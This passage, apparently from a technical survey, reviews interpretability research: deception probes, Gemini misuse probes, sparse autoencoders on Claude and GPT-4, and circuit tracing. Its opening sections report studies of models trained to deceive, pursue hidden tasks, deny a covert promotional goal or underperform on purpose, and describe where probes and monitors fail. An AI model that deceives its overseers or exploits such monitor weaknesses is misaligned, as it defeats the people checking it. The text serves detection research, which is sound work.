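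von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They told the model to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared its answers with those it gave as an ordinary assistant. Six of the eight had an AUROC of at least 0.86, although they could have succeeded simply by recognising the instruction to play a character. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answers after the same instruction. A probe based on the Apollo training data fell from 0.862 to 0.438, worse than guessing.

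In another test, the true answer broke an instruction and the false answer followed it. For example, the model received the question 7 + 6 and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The true answer was "(13)" and the false one was "[11]". The probe with the Apollo data had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually rated the false answer as more truthful. Of the eight earlier probes, seven scored below 0.4, including both versions of one probe. The eighth scored 0.956 but gave reversed results on other tests.

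von Klinski and colleagues designed a new probe by adding training examples in which the instructions demanded false answers. It scored 1.000 on the obedience test, which is unsurprising because its training had separated truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 on the characters, which were not in its training data, is stronger evidence that better examples can fix much of the problem.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on a much larger and more varied set of 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. They gave agents a legitimate task and a hidden one, then tested whether the probes could identify the steps that served the hidden task. The probes kept improving as they added training data, up to the full set, and worked much better on larger models than on the smallest. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the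 strongest language model that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning.

Some of Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probes were small neural networks that combined activations from several layers and many tokens. On Kimi K3, an ensemble of linear probes scored 0.89, while two more complex designs scored 0.98. The differences on the other large models were small. They set the thresholds for their detection rates using the test data, so the rates may be worse in deployment, where the threshold has to be chosen beforehand.

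These researchers also tested probes on the kinds of hidden goals that earlier probes had failed to detect. They trained a probe for each of eight models, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the models, but only 0.63 on one trained to do badly at mathematics. The median across all eight was 0.908. A baseline without probes, which asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of its possible replies, scored 0.913. The probes were better than this baseline at detecting hidden tasks, but had no clear advantage in detecting hidden goals.

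Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probe on their own model, which promoted a fictional company to business customers and denied doing so. The probe caught 94 per cent of those denials at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. With free users, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of its denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. A probe can therefore miss a goal if the auditor never creates the conditions in which the model acts on it.

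### Misuse probes for Gemini

Google uses probes on publicly available versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to label because someone defending a computer system may ask much the same questions as an attacker. The training data therefore included harmless security questions as well as attacks.

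The simplest probe computes a weighted sum at every token and averages the results. If $x_j$ is the activation vector at token j of a prompt with n tokens, its score before adding b and applying the logistic function is

$$f = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j.$$

Kramár and colleagues trained the probe on short prompts, then tested it on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, which they made by surrounding a request with computer code. The probe missed 99.13 per cent of the attacks.

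Averaging explains this. Suppose that a 300-token attack scores 4 at every token and that harmless code scores −1. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.998, almost the same as for code alone. Using the highest score instead gives 4 and catches the attack, but one unusual token among 900,000 can then cause a false alarm. One probe that used maximum scores flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts.

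The probe that the researchers selected for further tests averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. In this simplified version, a stray token with a score of 4 among nine at −1 gives an average of only −0.5, while a window inside the attack still gives 4. The real probe first passes the activations through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token within a window.

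| Method | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Probe also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
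| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The short prompts in the false-alarm column are ordinary coding requests. The linear probe with a moving average raised false alarms on 75 per cent of harmless conversations about security, which makes its low miss rates less impressive. The selected probe solved most of the problem with length, but it still missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns. It also missed 42 per cent of a set of prompts designed to get past safeguards, compared with 21 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

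Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Running a trained probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested combinations in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the doubtful ones. One combination had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, with false alarms on ordinary prompts weighted most heavily, and cost about a fiftieth as much. The margins of uncertainty were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

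### New data and updated models

Other 2026 studies tested probes under smaller changes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.630 on another, although the model was the same. Describing each activation vector by its relation to a set of reference examples raised this to 0.753. The probes in *Legible Failures* were more robust. On six models, they kept their advantage over the models' own confidence when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information.

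Rounding differences are a smaller problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing the numerical precision, or the number of prompts processed together, reversed fewer than one in a thousand verdicts on prompts. But while a model is generating text, the same differences can change the next word, and the probe is then applied to different text.

A developer who updates a model may also have to repair its probes, because w was fitted to the old activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled texts and learned how to convert the new activations into the old form. This repaired the probe in all 111 cases that needed it. But Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, a level at which a probe would still rank nearly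 a third of pairs wrongly.

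## Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, from a large sample of a model's activations, and rebuilds each activation vector by adding up a few of those directions. Researchers call the directions features, though the model itself may not use all of them.

### How the method works

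An SAE is a network with two layers. The encoder computes a strength for each feature, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, feature i has the strength

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i),$$

where x is the activation vector and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The reconstruction is

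$$\hat x = c + \sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Training adjusts the encoder vectors e, the directions d and the constants b and c to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Without the factor ‖d‖, training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

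Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the three directions spaced evenly around a circle from the earlier superposition example, the constants are zero and λ is 0.2. For x = (1, 0), only the first feature is active, at strength 1, so the reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is 0.2. Reducing the strength to 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a slightly lower total of 0.19. Training therefore favours weaker activations, a bias known as shrinkage.

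Suppose the first feature is French text, the second is chess, and the two often occur together. Their sum is (½, √3/2), which also has length 1. Rebuilding it from the two features at full strength adds 0.4 to the loss, but a fourth feature in the direction of the sum would add only 0.2. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by adding a feature for French writing about chess, even if the model only ever combines the two separate features.

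In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty in their work on OpenAI's GPT-4. Their SAE keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the others to zero. This avoids shrinkage and lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's first dictionary came from a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these neurons, which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

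The researchers had first tried to prevent polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated contexts, by training models whose neurons were rarely active together. The neurons stayed polysemantic, and a toy case shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only in the first context, the model predicts perfectly there but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two of the contexts, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, in which the neuron is polysemantic. Since this happens even without superposition, the researchers turned to decomposing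 models after training.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. More powerful methods for finding such dictionaries existed, but the researchers worried that these might recover features that the model itself could not read. An SAE is built much like an MLP block, so it should be about as powerful as one.

Researchers did not yet know whether the method would work on a large model. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a model in commercial use. Anthropic has not published the model's size. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per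 cent of the features were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. One person would need 100 working years to examine the remaining 12 million or so at a minute each.

### Labelling a feature and testing the label

Software therefore did most of the labelling. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, read passages that activated a feature, wrote an explanation and used it to predict the feature's activations on other text. By this test, 100 randomly chosen features were considerably more interpretable than 100 randomly chosen neurons. Most features also did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

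The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, in many languages and in photographs, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. Weaker activations include other landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the name is misleading because it fits less than a tenth of the feature's activations, judging by eye from the published graph. Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations affect the model most. They had more trouble with the opposite error, where a feature does not activate when its subject is present, and could offer only basic checks for it.

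Steering tests whether the label also fits the feature's effect on the output. The researcher changes the feature's strength from f to a chosen value f* while the model runs:

$$x' = x + (f^* - f)\,d.$$

When the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal strength, Claude identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature for errors in computer code was more informative. It activated on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, and on divisions by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers raised its strength on a correct program, Claude predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, Claude predicted the output the program would have given without the fault.

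These experiments confirm predictions that nobody had used to write the features' labels. But they set features to several times their normal maximum, which shows what a feature can do to the model, not necessarily what it does in ordinary use. To test ordinary use, Templeton and colleagues removed features that were active at their natural strengths. They gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked how John feels. Of all the active features, the two that most favoured "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

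### Boroughs without a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked. To see whether their dictionaries had a feature for each one, Templeton and colleagues gave the model each borough's name, took the five most active features and had a person judge whether any of their explanations referred specifically to that borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

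How often a concept occurs in text largely determined whether a dictionary had a feature for it. A dictionary with N live features became more likely than not to include a concept when the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one in N. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary of about a billion live features. Reading that many features at a minute each would take about 8,000 working years. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computing than training Claude did.

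The reconstruction may still carry some information about the boroughs that lack their own feature, because several features can identify a place in combination. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City. The model also may not have a separate direction for each borough.

### Why 98.2 per cent can mean a tenth

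Researchers can test coverage more broadly by replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Gao and colleagues did this with a dictionary of 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens at a layer five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7 per cent of the dictionary's features were dead. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent as much computing power.

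By the measure that earlier studies had used, the same dictionary scored 98.2 per cent. That measure compares the loss with reconstructions against the loss when the activations are all set to zero:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with its activations set to zero and 2.18 with the reconstructions in their place. The reconstructions recover 9.82 of the 10-point difference, or 98.2 per cent. But large models improve slowly as developers add computing power. If lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2.0 takes ten times as much computing power, the model with reconstructions performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the original's computing power.

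Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers computed, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. In the example, a far weaker model with a loss of 3.0 would still score 90 per cent. The comparison with training compute is stricter because it shows the differences between good models. However, it doesn't identify which abilities suffer, and it measures only the effect of replacing one layer's activations.

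Both figures can be calculated without understanding the features. Gao and colleagues did require an understanding of the features in an experiment on GPT-2 small, a much older model. They automatically described each feature as a set of token patterns, used those patterns to calculate how strongly the feature should activate, and ran the model on the calculated values. At best, the model did better than one that predicts each token from the previous one alone. The process lost most of what the dictionary had captured, partly because token patterns are too simple to describe many features.

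### The part that larger dictionaries do not reach

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. Even that may not be enough. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance that their GPT-4 dictionaries left unexplained, they got

$$0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where C is the computing power spent on the dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's own pretraining. At a hundred-thousandth, the formula gives about 0.24. At C = 1, far beyond anything they tried, it gives 0.15, and no amount of computing brings it below 0.09.

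Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this remainder in two Gemma models and in Llama-3.1-8B, using about 247,000 activation vectors. They split each vector into three parts:

$$x = \hat x + Bx + r.$$

Here B is a fixed matrix fitted to predict the SAE's error from the original activations, and r is the remaining error. B predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the errors, depending on the dictionary. If the errors were random, B could not predict them. Large and small dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

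As the dictionaries grew, the predictable part of the error shrank, as one would expect if it contained features that smaller dictionaries had missed. The remainder r stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active features was fixed. SAEs trained on r alone reconstructed it poorly and found features that were less interpretable. Even so, r damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest. Engels and colleagues reduced r somewhat by using features from earlier layers, so part of the problem may lie in the SAE rather than the model. Their forecast for much larger dictionaries assumes that the trend continues.

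### Features that split and features with holes

A larger dictionary also splits some features into several. The 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude has one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million one has two, and the 34-million one has eleven. This splitting isn't necessarily misleading, but it means the number of features depends on the dictionary's size.

A related fault is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested whether SAE features could identify the first letter of a word. One feature in Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S" and activated on most such words, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" had absorbed some of the "starts with S" direction. Once this component was removed, switching off the "short" feature no longer affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

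The sparsity penalty encourages this arrangement. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. Using two separate features for the word "short" gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activation just as well with a penalty of √2λ, or about 1.41λ, so the general "starts with S" feature can stay inactive. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the more general one failed to activate when both were present.

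They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds that others had released, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity did not eliminate it. None of the SAE features matched an ordinary linear probe at identifying first letters. An engineer who used a feature labelled "deception" as an alarm could face the same problem, because the alarm might miss the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own features.

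### Good scores from untrained models

Méloux and colleagues' survey of spurious explanations included SAEs trained on networks with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported the main experiment of this kind in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

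For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write a label for each. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked and used it to predict from the label whether the markings matched the feature's activations. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from trained and random networks scored about equally well. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that assigned a new random vector to every occurrence of a word.

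The control suggests that, as with the probes on random copies of BERT, words stay distinguishable after passing through random layers. An SAE can therefore give a rare word such as "serendipitous" its own feature. The label "the word serendipitous" is then accurate, but it describes the text, not anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in the random models, features mostly responded to one token or a few, even in later layers. The gap in scores was also wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had distinguished trained from random networks in the one-layer case. So the result does not show that Claude's features are spurious. The code-error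 feature covers many different mistakes and changes the model's output in the expected way. But a high average score for a whole dictionary is weak evidence that it has captured learned computation.

### Whether the dictionaries help with anything

If SAEs recover the concepts a model uses, they should make some practical task easier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this by probing on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They compared ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with probes on at most 128 SAE features. They expected the SAE to help most when labels were scarce, because a probe that chooses among meaningful features should be less likely to overfit than one that weighs thousands of raw activations.

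The researchers imagined an engineer who uses validation examples to pick a method for each task. They then asked whether the engineer would do better on new examples if the options included SAE probes. They chose this test because trying many SAE probes and reporting only the best would have exaggerated the probes' value. With plenty of data, the engineer would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without SAE probes.

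| Difficulty | How they varied it | Benefit from SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | None on average |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | None on average |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | None on average |
| Changed test data | 8 tasks, with changes such as another language | Often worse than an ordinary probe |

The feature labels were somewhat useful. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied on eight features, one of which concerned laboratory equipment. Dropping the irrelevant ones improved the probe's AUROC on the changed test data by 0.024. But in other cases where SAEs had seemed to offer insight, such as finding faulty datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues could get similar results without them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once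 the researchers tried hard enough to find a good alternative.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority for the time being.

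Sam Marks, who had used SAE features to correct a biased classifier, disputed what the probing experiments show. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes, because a probe with enough clean labels can find the best direction for a concept directly, and an SAE only gives it a slightly degraded copy of the same activations. In Marks's view, the experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few sensible concepts. A negative result would count against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs.

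One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision was based on much more than one experiment. The other evidence included absorption, missing features and failed attempts at other tasks. The size of the gap also mattered, because a dictionary that contained the right concept should at least have come close to the probe. Another participant in the exchange with Marks suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the benchmark, in which case the SAE could capture the model's concept correctly and still score worse than the probe. A fairer test would check whether the SAE's features predict what the model does next, such as refusing a request.

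The strongest argument for SAEs is that they can help with tasks for which nobody has labels. Marks's example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If every available example of one profession is a man and every example of the other is a woman, the labelled data can't separate profession from gender, but a person can read the features and delete those about gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well, so this task was easier than it had seemed. Templeton and colleagues had earlier argued that although a dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, one or two prompts are often enough afterwards to find a relevant feature among millions, whereas every new probe needs its own dataset.

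SAEs are still used in this more modest role, to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Google DeepMind itself released a new open collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025, for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection also includes transcoders, which imitate what an MLP block computes instead of only reconstructing activations. Cammarata and others go further than the DeepMind team and argue that neurons can be interpreted without a learned dictionary.

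### The strong feature hypothesis

Most of these tests measure how well SAEs find a model's features. In 2024, Lewis Smith, a member of the DeepMind team, had questioned whether a model has to consist of features at all. Smith accepts the good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. He questions the strong feature hypothesis, which is that networks represent everything this way and that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand. If that hypothesis is true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the model, and a developer could check the model for danger by going through the dictionary's list of features.

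Smith doubts that the world divides into a fixed set of simple concepts that such a list could contain. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a collection of breeds. A model that represents three colours and three shapes needs six directions, but a large SAE might list nine coloured shapes, similar to the entry for French writing about chess in the earlier example. The longer list looks more detailed but hides the fact that the model represents colour and shape separately.

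Some directions may also have no meaning outside the computation. They would be like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times, which matches nothing in the program's input or output. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activated such a direction would probably call it uninterpretable, because its meaning would be clear only from how the rest of the network used it.

Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing a statement of it anywhere. Saying that a network recognises Arabic using an Arabic feature does not explain how the feature recognises Arabic. Eventually the explanation has to describe machinery that does the recognising itself. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched 200 moves ahead and found better average outcomes, but no part of the program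 stores that reason. In the same way, a model might pursue a goal or mislead its users without having a feature for either, and an inspector with a complete dictionary of its features would not detect the behaviour.

This is an argument about what is possible, and nobody has found a search of that kind inside a language model's weights. Engels and others have found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models that need at least two dimensions, which is more direct evidence against the narrower claim that every feature is a single direction. Some readers objected that the strong hypothesis is too vague to test. A direction that makes no sense to people may be an artefact of the SAE or a real feature that they don't understand, and nobody can tell which with current methods.

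Smith's argument is compatible with finding particular features and using them, but it gives researchers reason not to treat a clean inventory of features as a guarantee. Researchers usually catalogue the features first and then look for the circuits that connect them. If a direction gets its meaning from how the network uses it, they have to trace the computation first to know what the features are.

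## Tracing single answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers first traced circuits in language models without a dictionary of features, treating whole attention heads as the parts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this by hand for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied one grammatical task, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary".

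They measured performance with logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's on average, which makes "Mary" about e^3.56, or 35, times as likely as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model and task, presumably because there "Mary" needed a higher logit than every other token, not just "John".

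### Patching one sentence into another

Activation patching copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on the sentence about Mary and John, then on a sentence with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The researcher saves each head's output from the second run, then reruns the original sentence with one head's output replaced by the saved one. The later layers recompute their outputs. If the logit gap falls from 3.56 to 1, the head was carrying information that the model used to choose Mary. If the gap stays the same, the head may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may have compensated for the change.

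Wang and colleagues mostly used a narrower version called path patching, which sends the substituted output only along chosen routes, such as those that reach the final logits without passing through any other attention head. They looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input.

Three heads late in the model, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy the name into the prediction. They attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because four heads in earlier layers reduce their attention to "John". Those four rely on other heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two heads that consistently make the correct name less likely.

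To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with random names. The logit gap was still 87 per cent of the original. But a smaller circuit, which left out two of the seven classes, came closer to the full model, so this test could not show which account was more complete. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether performance falls equally in both. It did for randomly chosen sets of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst sets, the difference reached 3.09, almost the whole effect. GPT-2 small therefore had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked. All these tests left the MLP blocks running, and the model could not do the task when the researchers removed every MLP block after the first.

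The circuit did lead to a successful prediction about behaviour. A model that discounts repeated names should struggle if Mary's name is repeated too. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small wrongly prefer "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Repeating John's name instead lowered the error rate to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

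### Answering multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects. The model has to know the answer and then find its letter, and smaller models fail at the second step. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32 per cent when the researchers scored the text of the answers. The large model scored 68 per cent on letters. The researchers studied only the step from answer to letter, on six subjects that Chinchilla was good at.

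Each head and MLP block adds a vector to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate its direct contribution to each answer letter's logit from a single run. Just 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80 per cent of the positive contributions. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the outputs of all 45 from one question into another, Chinchilla mostly gave the first question's correct letter.

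The most interesting of these were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the right letter and copy it. Another head, in layer 24, gathers information from the text of the correct answer, and the correct letter heads use this to form their queries. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron. This suggested a simple explanation, in which the query encodes a position in the list, such as third, and matches the key of the label at that position.

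The researchers tested the explanation by changing the questions. It held when they changed the punctuation or removed the introductory sentence. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently represent both an item's place in the list and the particular letters A to D. Testing only on ordinary exam questions would not have revealed this, because each letter always appears in the same place in the list.

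### Why ablation underestimates importance

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the logit gap fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, most of which had been doing something similar or related, took over the copying. The researchers suspected that this was due to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not come to depend on any of them.

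McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the correct answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it by less. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

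Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the logit for "baseball". If a researcher removes the layer and later layers restore 7, the logit falls by only 3. The layer's direct effect is 10, but ablation measures its total effect, which is 3. A researcher who ranked layers by ablation might discard this one and keep a layer with a smaller direct effect whose removal later layers don't offset. Ranking by direct effect is no better, because early layers contribute almost nothing directly to the answer but have large total effects through later layers.

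The experiment also partly causes the compensation, since the backup heads take over only after the damage. McGrath and colleagues could not say why models can compensate for damage that never occurs in ordinary use. They speculated that training may occasionally break parts of the network, which would make robustness useful while the model is learning.

### A replacement model for Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing features instead of whole heads and layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

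The method relies on transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input through a list of sparse features, so it can stand in for the block. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths and the predicted MLP output are

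$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}.$$

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions across all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations because each feature can write to many layers. When a model strengthens the same idea layer after layer, ordinary transcoders list a feature for each step, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature for the whole sequence. In one comparison, this cut the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the shorter path can be misleading. For a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer version left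 out this interaction.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the features could replace all the MLP blocks at once. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement version with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. To exclude the easiest tokens, they used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80 per cent. The 50 per cent figure does not apply to Haiku. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model.

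To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the stream at their values from Haiku's own run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make up for any mistakes in them.

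With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum. A source feature with strength $a_s$ contributes

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to a target feature t, where the weight w depends on the prompt through the frozen attention. Suppose a target receives 3 from one feature, 0.5 from another and 0.5 from error terms. Its total input is 4, and the researcher can account for seven eighths of it. An attribution graph shows these contributions for a whole prompt, with arrows running from the input tokens, features and error terms to the predicted token.

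Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software prunes the graph. It takes the absolute size of each contribution and rescales the contributions arriving at each node so that they sum to one. If M is the resulting table, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I-M)^{-1} - I,$$

where I is the identity matrix. The software keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of them and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked well enough.

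### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

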